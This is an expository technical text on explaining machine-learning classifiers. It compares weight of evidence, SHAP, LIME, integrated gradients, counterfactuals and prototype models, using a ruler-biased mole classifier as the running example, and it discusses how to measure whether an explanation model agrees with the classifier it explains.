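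Researchers have also applied weight of evidence to other kinds of feature. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) calculates it for visual concepts and demonstrates the result on skin-cancer images. *Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023) uses it to explain which observed actions suggest that someone is pursuing one goal rather than another. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) uses it to judge other explanations, by running LIME or SHAP repeatedly on one input and calculating how strongly the runs support a claim about which features matter. If the claim comes from the method's own average result, the score measures consistency rather than correctness, because a method that repeats the same mistake every time scores very high.

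### The relation to explanations of the posterior

LIME and SHAP divide up the classifier's output, which is a posterior probability, whereas weight of evidence divides up the likelihood. Bayes' rule connects the two. If x₋ⱼ stands for every feature except feature j, then

log [p(xⱼ|A, x₋ⱼ) / p(xⱼ|B, x₋ⱼ)] = log [p(A|x) / p(B|x)] − log [p(A|x₋ⱼ) / p(B|x₋ⱼ)]

The left side is the weight of feature j when it comes last, and the right side is the change in the posterior log odds when that feature becomes known. For the flu patient, chills and sneezing give odds of 0.625 in favour of flu, and adding fever raises them to 0.75. The odds grow by a factor of 1.2, which gives the same weight of 0.18 as before.

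*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) applies the right-hand side to image networks. The method replaces a patch of the photograph with samples that fit its surroundings, averages the network's probabilities over the samples, and compares the log odds with and without the real patch. It needs no class densities and uses the target classifier itself, so it tests more directly what the network responds to. Patches that are easy to predict from their surroundings get little weight, like the duplicate record of a missed payment. In a photograph of an elephant, the ears were the main evidence for one species over the others. The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image on the networks in the paper.

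Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that weight of evidence and LIME can coincide for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log odds. The weight of evidence of feature i is its coefficient times its value, wᵢxᵢ, if the features contribute independently and the constant term equals the prior log odds. LIME produces the same coefficients if it is fitted to the log odds with no complexity penalty and unlimited samples.

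The condition on the constant term is easy to violate. In the one-axis example from the first section, the log odds of A were 4.5 − 3z, with equal priors. At z = 1.2, the weight of evidence is 0.9 in favour of A, but the coefficient times the value is −3.6, which looks like strong evidence against A. The two numbers are equal if the analyst measures z from 1.5, where both classes are equally likely.

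SHAP uses a different zero. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, derive a formula for Shapley values on the log odds of naive Bayes, filling in unknown features from their overall distribution:

Shapley value = weight of evidence − average weight of evidence of that feature over the population

In the flu example, 32 per cent of all patients have a fever. The weight is 1.39 with a fever and −1.39 without one, so the average weight is −0.50. Subtracting this average from 1.39 gives a Shapley value of 1.89 for having a fever. A weight of zero means that the symptom is equally common in both classes, while a Shapley value of zero means that the weight equals the average over all patients. On ten datasets, the two methods ranked the features similarly, with average rank correlations between 0.82 and 1. Lemaire and colleagues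 note that some of this agreement may come from the classifier's learned feature weights, which multiply both quantities.

Outside naive Bayes, Sudjianto and Burakov give three conditions under which a Shapley explanation of a classifier equals the order-averaged weight of evidence. The classifier's probabilities must be correct, the unknown features must follow their distribution given the known ones, and the averaging must use probabilities, not log odds. The last condition matters because the two averages differ. If the log odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, their average is 2, but the average probability corresponds to log odds of 1.05.

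Even when the totals agree, a feature can provide evidence about a class without the classifier using it. Suppose a loan file has two identical records of a missed payment and the classifier uses only one. Averaging over orders gives each record half the evidence, since both are equally informative about default, but changing the unused record would not affect the decision. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore warn banks against presenting weights of evidence as the reasons for refusing a loan, because those reasons have to explain the difference between the applicant's score and the scores of people who passed.

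## Comparison with other post-hoc explanations

A likelihood explanation can give weight to a feature that the target classifier ignores. Other post-hoc methods have different weaknesses because each is used to answer a different question about the decision.

Suppose a network sorts photographs of moles into benign and malignant. In its training data, doctors had often placed a ruler beside the malignant moles, so the network learned to treat a ruler as evidence of cancer. It classifies a harmless dark mole as malignant because the photograph includes a ruler. The table gives the network's log odds of "malignant" for this photograph (bottom right) and for three altered versions of it.

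| | No ruler | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Pale mole | −3 | −2 |
| Dark mole | −2 | 1 |

Log odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 73 per cent. Darkness alone and a ruler alone each raise the log odds by 1, but together they raise them by 4.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a classifier's score among the features of the input. The simplest method, occlusion, hides one feature at a time and records the change in the score. Hiding the ruler lowers the log odds from 1 to −2, so the ruler gets 3. Darkness also gets 3, so the shares add up to 6, although hiding both features lowers the log odds by only 4.

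LIME runs the network on many randomly altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If the original has a weight of 1, each copy with one change has a weight of 1/2, and the copy with both changes has a weight of 1/4, the ruler's coefficient is 2.33.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, the averages over all feature orders described in the previous section. If the baseline is a pale mole without a ruler, the ruler adds 1 when it comes first and 3 when it comes after darkness, so its share is the average, 2. The shares of the two features add up to 4.

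Integrated gradients moves from a baseline input x′ to the real input x in a straight line and averages the gradient of the score along the way:

share of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient of the score with respect to xᵢ

If the mole darkens and the ruler appears at the same rate, the gradient for the ruler rises from 1 to 3 and averages 2, which is also the ruler's share under SHAP.

All these numbers are correct, and any of them would alert a doctor to the ruler. They differ because the effect of the ruler depends on the darkness of the mole, and each method handles this dependence differently. (LIME and SHAP match the weight of evidence only under the conditions given in the previous section.)

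The baseline can hide a feature completely. If the baseline photograph contains a ruler, the ruler's share is zero under both SHAP and integrated gradients. If the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a share of zero, including those in the ruler's markings. With LIME, the result also varies with the randomly altered copies of the image, some of which may not resemble any training image.

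LIME and SHAP need only the network's outputs, but many of them. In *Learning to Explain*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) used 1,000 samples per text for SHAP and 50 gradient steps for integrated gradients. Occlusion took one query for each word or piece of a word, but it also depends on what replaces the blanked-out word. They tried several replacements and kept the one with the most stable results.

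### Nearest neighbours and influence functions

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training examples whose embeddings are closest to the input's. For the misclassified mole, these would probably be dark malignant moles photographed beside rulers. A doctor may notice only the moles in these images and conclude that the network based its prediction on a real resemblance.

Being similar to an input does not mean that an example caused the prediction. Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example, by calculating how the loss on the new input would change if the network were retrained with slightly more weight on that example:

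influence = −(gradient of the loss on the new input)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the training example)

Both gradients are with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The training example's gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters, and H⁻¹ converts this into an estimate of how far they would move. A near-identical photograph that the network already fits almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero and therefore little influence, while a mislabelled photograph that looks quite different can have much more.

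Influence functions suit a developer who wants to find and correct bad training data. Their formula uses the Hessian, H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a network with ten million parameters, H has 100 trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at the bottom of a bowl-shaped region of the loss, which is often untrue of deep networks. Even an exact calculation could miss the problem with the rulers. If 500 training photographs contain a ruler, removing any one of them changes little, so none stands out as the cause.

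### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction. For the misclassified mole, removing the ruler and making the mole paler both lower the log odds to −2, so either could be given as the explanation. Removing the ruler reveals the network's mistake, but a doctor who is shown only the paler mole has no reason to suspect the ruler, because that explanation looks like sound medical reasoning.

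The choice between them depends on how the analyst measures the size of a change, and users may measure it differently. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 people preferred the closest counterfactual in only 64 per cent of cases. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* cites a study in which people explained misclassifications by editing the input. They often changed more than necessary, and their edits moved the input towards a class prototype. A typical benign mole may therefore be a more natural comparison for a doctor than the nearest photograph on the other side of the boundary.

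In a photograph, the smallest change that flips a prediction may be a pattern of noise too faint to see, so methods for images usually add a generative model to keep the result realistic. That model has its own errors and may fail to produce the change that matters.

Some explanations combine counterfactuals with attributions. *GFGE* (2026) gives an example from a recommendation system, in which the user learns which features contributed most to the recommended item's score and which changes would have produced a different recommendation.

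### Concept vectors

An analyst can use a concept vector to test whether a classifier is sensitive to something a person can name, such as a ruler. The analyst collects photographs with and without rulers and fits a linear classifier to their embeddings. The concept vector is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the photographs with rulers. The analyst then calculates how fast the original classifier's score for "malignant" rises as the embedding moves in this direction. If one step along the vector corresponded exactly to adding a ruler, the log odds would rise at a rate of 3 per step for a dark mole and 1 per step for a pale one.

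Repeating the calculation for many photographs shows whether rulers matter to the class in general. But the method only tests concepts that the analyst has thought of. If the photographs with rulers all came from one clinic, the vector may also represent that clinic's lighting. As Sadeghi and Becker found in language models, the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for changing the output. A poor vector may therefore produce a weak response even if the classifier uses rulers.

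### Prototypes for the same mistake

A likelihood-based explanation would show that the photograph is more likely among those the network called malignant than among those it called benign, along with prototypes of each group. Many of the malignant prototypes would contain rulers. This would show that rulers are common across the class of malignant predictions, which an attribution for one photograph doesn't show. But a doctor may still overlook the rulers, as with nearest neighbours. A typicality check would not help either, because a ruler is normal for this class.

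In *Alike Parts* (2026), Karolczak and Stefanowski address this by highlighting the features that the input shares with its nearest prototype and that have high importance scores. They also use importance scores when selecting prototypes, so that the chosen examples differ in which features matter. On six datasets, this maintained or improved the surrogate's agreement with the classifier. In the mole example, highlighting would direct the doctor to the ruler if the importance scores were right.

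| Method | Question it answers | Access and cost | Typical way of misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | How much did each feature contribute? | Outputs only; often hundreds or thousands of queries per input | Depends on the altered inputs or the baseline |
| Integrated gradients | How much did each feature contribute on the way from a baseline? | Gradients; about 50 steps per input | Gives nothing to features that match the baseline |
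| Nearest neighbours | Which training examples have similar embeddings? | Embeddings and training data; one run per stored example, then a search | The viewer sees the wrong similarity |
| Influence functions | Which training examples affected this prediction? | Gradients and training data; very expensive | Misses causes spread over many examples |
| Counterfactuals | What change would alter the prediction? | Outputs or gradients; a search, often with a generative model | Shows one of several possible changes |
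| Concept vectors | Does a named concept affect the score? | Embeddings, gradients and labelled examples; cheap once the examples exist | Mixes the concept with whatever accompanies it |
| Likelihood-based prototypes | Which class's examples does the input resemble more? | Embeddings and examples; one run per stored example, then one per input | Describes features that the classifier ignores |

*Comparables XAI* (2026) describes a user study in which prototypes improved understanding and raised trust, while counterfactuals revealed the model's limitations. Higher trust is harmful when the classifier is wrong, as it is about the mole. In the Bayesian Teaching experiment, saliency maps, not examples, helped people anticipate errors. Attributions or counterfactuals are therefore the better starting point for investigating a known mistake, while prototypes are more useful for checking whether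 the same mistake affects a whole class.

### Prototypes without densities: ProtoSurE

A prototype explanation doesn't need a probability model. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, which explains a large language model that classifies texts. It uses similarities to typical sentences to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier.

ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and uses a separate text encoder to turn each one into an embedding. It then measures the cosine similarity between each embedding and a set of prototype vectors. A linear layer multiplies each similarity by a weight for each class, and the sum over all sentences and prototypes gives the class scores. The prototypes start as k-means centres, and training adjusts them and the weights to match the answers of the language model for which ProtoSurE is a surrogate, so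 it needs no true labels. Two further terms in the training objective keep each prototype close to at least one real sentence and keep the prototypes different from one another. ProtoSurE displays each prototype as its nearest training sentence.

In the paper's example, a hotel review contains a sentence about a spotless room. Its similarity to a prototype for cleanliness is 0.92, and the prototype's weight for "positive" is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02. These contributions are exact for the surrogate, but it is less clear whether they measure opinion, since a cosine between sentence embeddings may largely reflect the topic. In the published version, the breakfast sentence is praise, and its similarity to the prototype is 0.75. The 2025 version uses a different breakfast sentence,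 mostly a complaint about cold pastries, with the same similarity and positive contribution.

Like KMEx, ProtoSurE has no measure of spread, so nothing warns the user when a text is unlike anything in the training data.

ProtoSurE gave the same answer as the language model for 89.6 per cent of texts on average, over four models and four datasets. Agreement was 98.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on hotel reviews, but 70.2 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopaedia entries with four possible labels, where about three explanations in ten would support an answer that the language model did not give. The method needs little data. With 128 hotel reviews, agreement with Llama-3.1-8B was 96.5 per cent, compared with 98.4 per cent for 1,024.

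Wei and colleagues also compared how well ProtoSurE and four attribution methods rank a text's sentences by importance. The fourth, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline input and passes the differences back through the network. The table shows averages over three language models and four datasets. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-ranked sentences, and sufficiency is the drop when only those sentences remain.

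| Measure | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | DeepLIFT | ProtoSurE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.128 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.114 | 0.175 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.162 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.166 | 0.130 |
| Share of sentences removed before the answer changes (lower is better) | 0.741 | 0.722 | 0.741 | 0.758 | 0.700 |
| Share of answers changed by removing the top sentence (higher is better) | 0.116 | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.165 |
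| Rank correlation with the effect of deletion (higher is better) | 0.056 | 0.068 | 0.092 | 0.017 | 0.100 |

(The paper gives ProtoSurE's average comprehensiveness as 0.192, but the individual results average 0.175.)

ProtoSurE has the best average on every measure. On the last measure, however, its lead over occlusion is negligible, and occlusion ranks slightly higher when the methods are ranked separately for each model and dataset.

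The comparison is fair only if the researchers removed the sentences from the language model's input and reran that model for all five methods. If they had rerun the surrogate to score ProtoSurE, they would have tested its explanations against its own output instead of the language model's. The main text doesn't specify which model they reran, but the results suggest it was the language model. ProtoSurE adds up separate sentence scores, so deleting a sentence from its input removes just that sentence's contribution, and rerunning the surrogate would have given a rank correlation close to 1 rather than 0.10.

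If so, the scores can be compared directly, because the accuracy of a sentence ranking about the language model doesn't depend on the method that produced it. But the prototypes may contribute little to ProtoSurE's ranking. ProtoSurE weights the words in each sentence using a relevancy map, an attribution that the researchers calculate from the language model's attention layers and gradients. They did not include this map among the methods they compared, so it might have done equally well alone.

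The test also does not check the stated reasons. It can support the claim that the sentence about the room mattered, but not the claim that it mattered because it resembled other sentences about cleanliness, since the language model never calculates that similarity. SHAP and occlusion estimate only how the words affect the model's output, so their explanations can be wrong in fewer ways.

The absolute scores are low for every method. On hotel reviews classified by GPT-4o-mini, ProtoSurE again did best, but removing its top-ranked sentences lowered the probability of the predicted class by only half a percentage point.

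### Classifiers that decide by density

An analyst can avoid the mismatch between explanation and decision by building a classifier that uses prototypes to decide. Many such models descend from ProtoPNet, which classifies images by comparing their parts with learned prototypes. It works in four steps:

1. A network turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. The model compares every region with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
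3. A linear layer turns these similarities into class scores.
4. At intervals during training, the model replaces each prototype with the vector of the most similar training patch from its class, so that a user can look at it.

The last step often reduces accuracy because the learned prototypes can lie far from any real patch. In *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues avoid most of this loss with MGProto, which gives each class a Gaussian mixture. They fit the mixture with a version of expectation-maximisation, so each centre is roughly an average of real patches and tends to lie near some of them. They also add a term that pushes each class's centres apart.

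Each Gaussian has the same fixed variance of 1/(2π) in every direction. This value makes the density at the centre exactly 1, so the density of a region with vector F under a prototype p is

exp(−π × squared distance between F and p)

For each prototype, MGProto takes the highest density over all the regions. It multiplies these densities by the mixture weights and adds them up to get a class score, p(x|c), then applies Bayes' rule with equal priors to get the class probabilities. Because the model keeps only the highest-density region for each prototype, p(x|c) is not strictly a probability density over images, but the model uses it as one in Bayes' rule.

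The sum of p(x|c) over all classes measures how typical an input is, and the model gives no answer if this sum is too low. In one example, a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow scores 0.891 for the correct species and 2.43 in total over 200 species. The posterior probability of the correct species is therefore only 0.891/2.43, or 37 per cent, despite the close match. A photograph of a dog scores at most 0.057 for any species, but its total is still 1.50 because 200 small scores add up. The best single score separates the two photographs more clearly than the total does.

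On the 200 bird species of CUB-200, MGProto with a ResNet34 network was 82.2 per cent accurate, compared with 72.4 per cent for ProtoPNet and 76.0 per cent for an ordinary network. Part of the gain came from two additions to the training objective that are separate from the mixtures, since accuracy was 79.6 per cent without them. With one prototype per species instead of ten, accuracy was still 80.5 per cent.

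To test outlier detection, Wang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of ordinary test images. A model trained on birds then accepted 0.05 per cent of car photographs and 7.6 per cent of photographs of cats and dogs. In a harder test, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and five other collections as outliers, their method accepted 23.8 per cent of the outliers on average, which ranked second among 13 methods. The best specialised detector accepted 21.5 per cent, and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 37.9 per cent.

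Other models use densities differently. In *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues combine a classifier with a decoder that turns embeddings back into images. Each class has one Gaussian, and for explanations the classes share a covariance, so the log odds are linear: f(z) = wᵀz + b. The nearest counterfactual with log odds δ then has an exact formula:

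new z = z + κw, where κ = (δ − f(z)) / wᵀw

In the one-axis example from the first section, f(z) = 4.5 − 3z. For z = 1.2 and a target of δ = 0, κ = −0.9/9 = −0.1, and the new position is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, which is on the boundary. The decoder turns this position into the counterfactual picture, so the same Gaussians provide the decision, the prototypes and the counterfactual.

GdVAE matched a black-box model of the same design when classifying faces by gender (both 96.7 per cent) but was less accurate on CIFAR-10 (65.1 against 69.0 per cent). Its prototypes also exposed a bias in a classifier for smiling, where both prototypes looked female. The classifier was slightly less accurate for men (89.9 per cent) than for women (91.1 per cent).

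*This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, by Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, presents ProtoFlow, which fits mixtures in the embedding space of an invertible network. Every point in that space corresponds to exactly one image, so a user can view a prototype's centre without searching for a similar training example. ProtoFlow was 91.5 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 but only 53.6 per cent on 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and it is limited to images of 64 by 64 pixels. An image of random noise had a high likelihood under ProtoFlow's prototypes, which suggests that likelihood alone is an unreliable measure of typicality.

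*ProtoGMVAE* (Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues, 2026) is less like the five-step procedure. It fits one mixture to all the data, with components that don't belong to any class. A branch of the network estimates the probability that an image belongs to each component, and a linear layer turns these probabilities into class scores. When the task was to separate odd from even digits, the prototypes still included every digit. Most of the prototypes from ProtoVAE, an earlier model with separate prototypes for each class, were unrecognisable shapes. ProtoGMVAE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.0 per cent, compared with 84.6 for ProtoVAE.

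In all four models, the prototypes or components take part in the decision, so the explanation cannot favour a different class from the classifier. However, the model compares vectors, and the pictures shown to users can give a wrong impression of them. Carmichael and colleagues trained two versions of ProtoFlow. In one, the prototypes' centres looked like recognisable objects, but random samples from the same prototypes looked like noise. In the other, the centres were blurry and the samples looked realistic. A user who saw only the centres would have a false idea of what the first version had learned. GdVAE has a similar weakness. Its counterfactuals have exactly the requested log odds as vectors, but when the researchers fed the decoded faces back into the smile classifier, the requested and actual probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.8.

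The larger drawback is that these models replace the existing classifier. A hospital that trains MGProto on the same photographs will not learn why its current network misjudged the mole.

### Built-in or post-hoc interpretability

Rudin argues for building interpretable models instead, because any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) adds that post-hoc explanations are often not unique and can seem adjustable at will. The ruler's shares of 3, 2.33 and 2 illustrate this, since an analyst who wanted to play down the ruler could choose a method or baseline that gave it a smaller share.

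*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises stronger criticisms from medicine before replying to them. Some critics regard post-hoc explanations as rationalisations that give only an illusion of understanding, and cite an experiment in which such methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained networks. Others point out that knowing how a model reached an answer does not show that the answer is right. There is also evidence of harm, including studies in which explanations made people rely more on automated advice or made people and models perform worse together.

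Rudin argues that, at least for structured data with meaningful features, the greater accuracy often claimed for black boxes is a myth. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a comparison in which interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as black boxes did. Results on images are mixed. MGProto was more accurate than an ordinary network on birds, while GdVAE was less accurate on CIFAR-10. There is no interpretable replacement of comparable ability for general-purpose language models, so a user who depends on one can't follow Rudin's advice.

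Hatherley and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they do not reproduce a model's reasoning. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and we still rely on them. In one study they cite, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw saliency maps along with the classifier's output. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed.

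These results show that some explanations are useful, but a useful explanation can still be unfaithful. A map that points to a suspicious area can help a radiologist regardless of what the network did with that area. The results also come from particular methods, so they do not support post-hoc explanation in general. Neither study tested prototypes with density models.

LIME, ProtoSurE and fitted class densities approximate the model by putting a second model in its place. Occlusion and counterfactuals test the network itself, though both sides tend to treat all post-hoc methods as approximations. If removing the ruler from an image lowers the network's log odds from 1 to −2, that is a fact about the network, though an incomplete one, and Rudin's argument doesn't make it false.

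Hatherley and colleagues also concede that a good reason for a decision may not be the one that produced it. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal for lack of money but really fears that it would change the manager's own role, so finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, a doctor who believes a prototype explanation that the mole resembles malignant moles might photograph it again in better light, with the ruler still beside it, and get the same wrong answer.

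## Testing whether the explanation agrees with the classifier

A doctor who reads that a mole resembles malignant examples needs to know at least that the explanation model and the classifier usually reach the same diagnosis. Checking this requires only the two models' outputs. The Bayesian Teaching experiments measured something different, whether people can predict the classifier.

### Agreement and accuracy

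Agreement is the share of inputs to which the classifier and the explanation model give the same class. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) calls it "surrogate fidelity". The analyst should measure it on held-out inputs, which were not used to fit the explanation model. Suppose an explanation model stores every example with the class that the classifier gave it, and copies the class of the nearest one. It will agree with the classifier on all the stored examples, however badly it does on new inputs. If the analyst also uses agreement to choose the layer or the number of centres, they should compute the final figure on another set of inputs that played no part in those choices.

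Accuracy compares a model with the true labels, so two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree often. Suppose there are two classes, and each model is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs. The models agree on every input if they make the same 100 errors, but if they never err on the same input, they disagree on 200, and agreement is 80 per cent.

| Errors in common | Agreement on all inputs, per cent | Where the classifier is right, per cent | Where the classifier is wrong, per cent |
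|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 88.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 82 | 90 | 10 |
| 50 | 90 | 94.4 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

More generally, the rate at which two models disagree can range from the difference between their error rates to the sum of them (*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023). The same limits apply with more than two classes, although the models can then also disagree by choosing different wrong classes for the same input.

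In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 ten times, varying only the random elements of training. The networks were about 94 per cent accurate, and two of them disagreed on 5.7 per cent of test images on average, roughly half the 12 per cent maximum possible at that accuracy. A retrained copy is a useful baseline for an explanation model. If the explanation model agrees with the classifier less often than a retrained copy does, it predicts the classifier's outputs less well than a network that never had access to them.

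### True labels or the classifier's predictions

Densities fitted to the true labels describe where the members of each class lie, while densities fitted to the classifier's predictions describe which inputs the classifier puts in each class. The two can differ considerably when the classifier makes systematic errors.

In the one-axis example, the classes are equally common, with means of 0 and 3 and variance 1. If B is a disease, the developers might make the classifier cautious by having it output B whenever z is above 0.5. An explanation model with densities fitted to the true labels switches to B at 1.5, so it disagrees with the classifier on every input between 0.5 and 1.5, which is 15.1 per cent of all inputs. The explanation model is more accurate than the classifier (93.3 against 84.3 per cent), but it does not reflect the classifier's caution, which a user would want explained.

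Now suppose the analyst sorts the examples by the classifier's output, fits two Gaussians with a shared variance, and uses the size of each group as its prior. The switch moves to 0.81, and agreement rises from 84.9 to 94.6 per cent. Agreement stays below 100 per cent because the classifier cuts the groups off sharply at 0.5, so they are no longer Gaussian.

Replacing the true labels with the network's predictions makes no difference if the densities are fitted to training data that the network classifies perfectly. The bird network that Boubekki and Clemmensen studied was right on all its training photographs, so both sets of labels would have given the same densities. To capture the network's errors, the analyst has to fit the densities to its predictions on inputs it was not trained on.

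Several of the main published methods group examples by their true labels. Lee and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to these groups, and KMEx computes its centroids from them. Dreyer and colleagues also fitted each mixture to the training samples of one labelled class, although their relevance scores come from the network. This helped them find labelling errors, and true labels remain a reasonable choice for checking a dataset. Wei and colleagues instead trained ProtoSurE on the language model's own answers, and the weight-of-evidence method for black boxes also uses predictions.

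### Agreement on the classifier's errors

An accurate explanation model will agree with the classifier on most of the inputs that the classifier gets right, because both are right. Where the classifier is wrong, the explanation model can agree only by making the same mistake. Agreement on these inputs is therefore the strongest evidence that the explanation model matches the classifier. These are also often the inputs that users most want explained.

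In the table above, two models whose errors were unrelated would have about ten errors in common. They would agree on 82 per cent of cases overall, but the explanation model would reproduce only a tenth of the classifier's mistakes. The retrained CIFAR-10 networks show the same contrast, agreeing on 97.4 per cent of the correctly classified images and 46.2 per cent of the misclassified ones.

Measuring agreement on the classifier's errors requires a large test set, because accurate classifiers make few errors. With 100 errors and agreement on half of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 60 per cent. The analyst should count agreement only when both models predict the same wrong class. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog and the explanation model labels it as a frog, the user will see pictures of frogs as the explanation for the label "dog".

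### What other measures add to the raw rate

**Agreement beyond chance.** Raw agreement can be high just because one class is very common. If a classifier labels 95 per cent of moles benign, an explanation model that labels every mole benign agrees with it 95 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To get the expected agreement, the analyst multiplies the two models' shares of inputs for each class, then adds up the products. For the moles it is also 95 per cent, so kappa is zero. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two automatic methods for judging whether a language model's stated reasoning was faithful agreed on 82.3 per cent of one group of cases, but kappa was only 0.35.

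Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, apply kappa to errors instead of classes. They calculate how often two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would be both right or both wrong if their errors were independent:

expected overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate would overlap by chance, with both right or both wrong, on 82 per cent of inputs. If each makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs and 50 of those errors are on the same inputs, the observed overlap is 90 per cent and kappa is 0.44. This version of kappa, called error consistency, measures whether the models tend to get the same inputs wrong, whereas raw overlap mostly reflects their accuracy, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out. Error consistency is less useful when the two accuracies are far apart, because kappa then cannot be high, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error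 Consistency* (2025) notes that it is undefined when both models are perfect. It also counts a cat that one model labels a dog and the other a frog as an overlap, because both models are wrong.

**Agreement near the decision boundary.** Most test inputs may be so easy that any sensible model would classify them the same way. A model's margin on an input is the gap between its two highest class probabilities. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two models can disagree on an input only if the total difference between their class probabilities is larger than the smaller of their margins. The analyst can therefore group inputs by the classifier's margin and report agreement for each group. With the cautious classifier and the densities fitted to true labels, agreement was 84.9 per cent overall, but 56 per cent within one unit of the classifier's boundary and 100 per cent everywhere else. This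 shows that the explanation model puts the boundary in the wrong place.

**Correlation of log odds.** The raw agreement rate treats a 51 per cent decision and a 99 per cent decision as the same. Correlating the two models' log odds shows whether the same inputs are clear-cut or borderline for both. The correlation should be calculated within each class, because a difference between the classes can inflate the overall figure. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues compared the log odds that two language models, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, gave to the answers to true-or-false questions. The squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 for those whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 for those whose correct answer was "false".

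Two models can disagree even when their log odds are perfectly correlated. If the cautious classifier's log odds of A are 1.5 − 3z and the explanation model's are 4.5 − 3z, the correlation is 1, yet the models disagree on 15.1 per cent of inputs. The average absolute difference between the log odds, which is 3 here, shows the error. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports both kinds of measure. The surrogates its language model built differed from the audited models by 0.126 in log odds on average, enough to change a probability near 50 per cent by about 3 percentage points.

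**Agreement on shifted inputs.** *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs, because two models can match on one kind of input and differ on another. Geirhos and colleagues compared image networks with people. Both were highly accurate on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare, so the researchers also used silhouettes, line drawings, and images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On the line drawings and mixed images, the networks' errors overlapped with people's barely more than expected by chance.

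For a mole classifier, the analyst could test agreement on photographs from another clinic or with different lighting. If agreement falls, the two models may depend on different features that happened to go together in the original data, or the new photographs may just lie far from the examples, where the fitted densities are unreliable. In both cases, the user should not rely on the explanation for such photographs.

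### KMEx: the same accuracy from a different last step

KMEx is a good test case because it changes only the network's final layer, replacing it with the nearest-centroid rule and using k-means to find the centroids for each class. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues tested it on a ResNet34 network with seven datasets. They used 20 centroids per class for CelebA, where the task was to tell men from women, and five per class for the other datasets.

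The table shows their accuracies, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the range of agreement possible for each pair of accuracies, calculated from the limits described earlier.

| Dataset | Original network, per cent | KMEx, per cent | Possible agreement, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8 to 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.4 | 92.3 | 84.7 to 99.9 |
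| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6 | 92.4 | 85.0 to 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 85.6 | 85.3 | 70.9 to 99.7 |
| STL-10 (objects) | 91.8 | 91.9 | 83.7 to 99.9 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.5 | 86.6 | 73.1 to 99.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 98.5 | 98.3 | 96.8 to 99.8 |

The accuracies of KMEx and the original network never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points, and the paper treats this as evidence that KMEx's predictions are faithful to the network's. But with accuracies this close, the two models could still disagree on anywhere from almost none to more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images. The disagreement is probably near the low end of that range, since both models use the same embeddings. Counting matching predictions would have measured it directly with almost no extra work.

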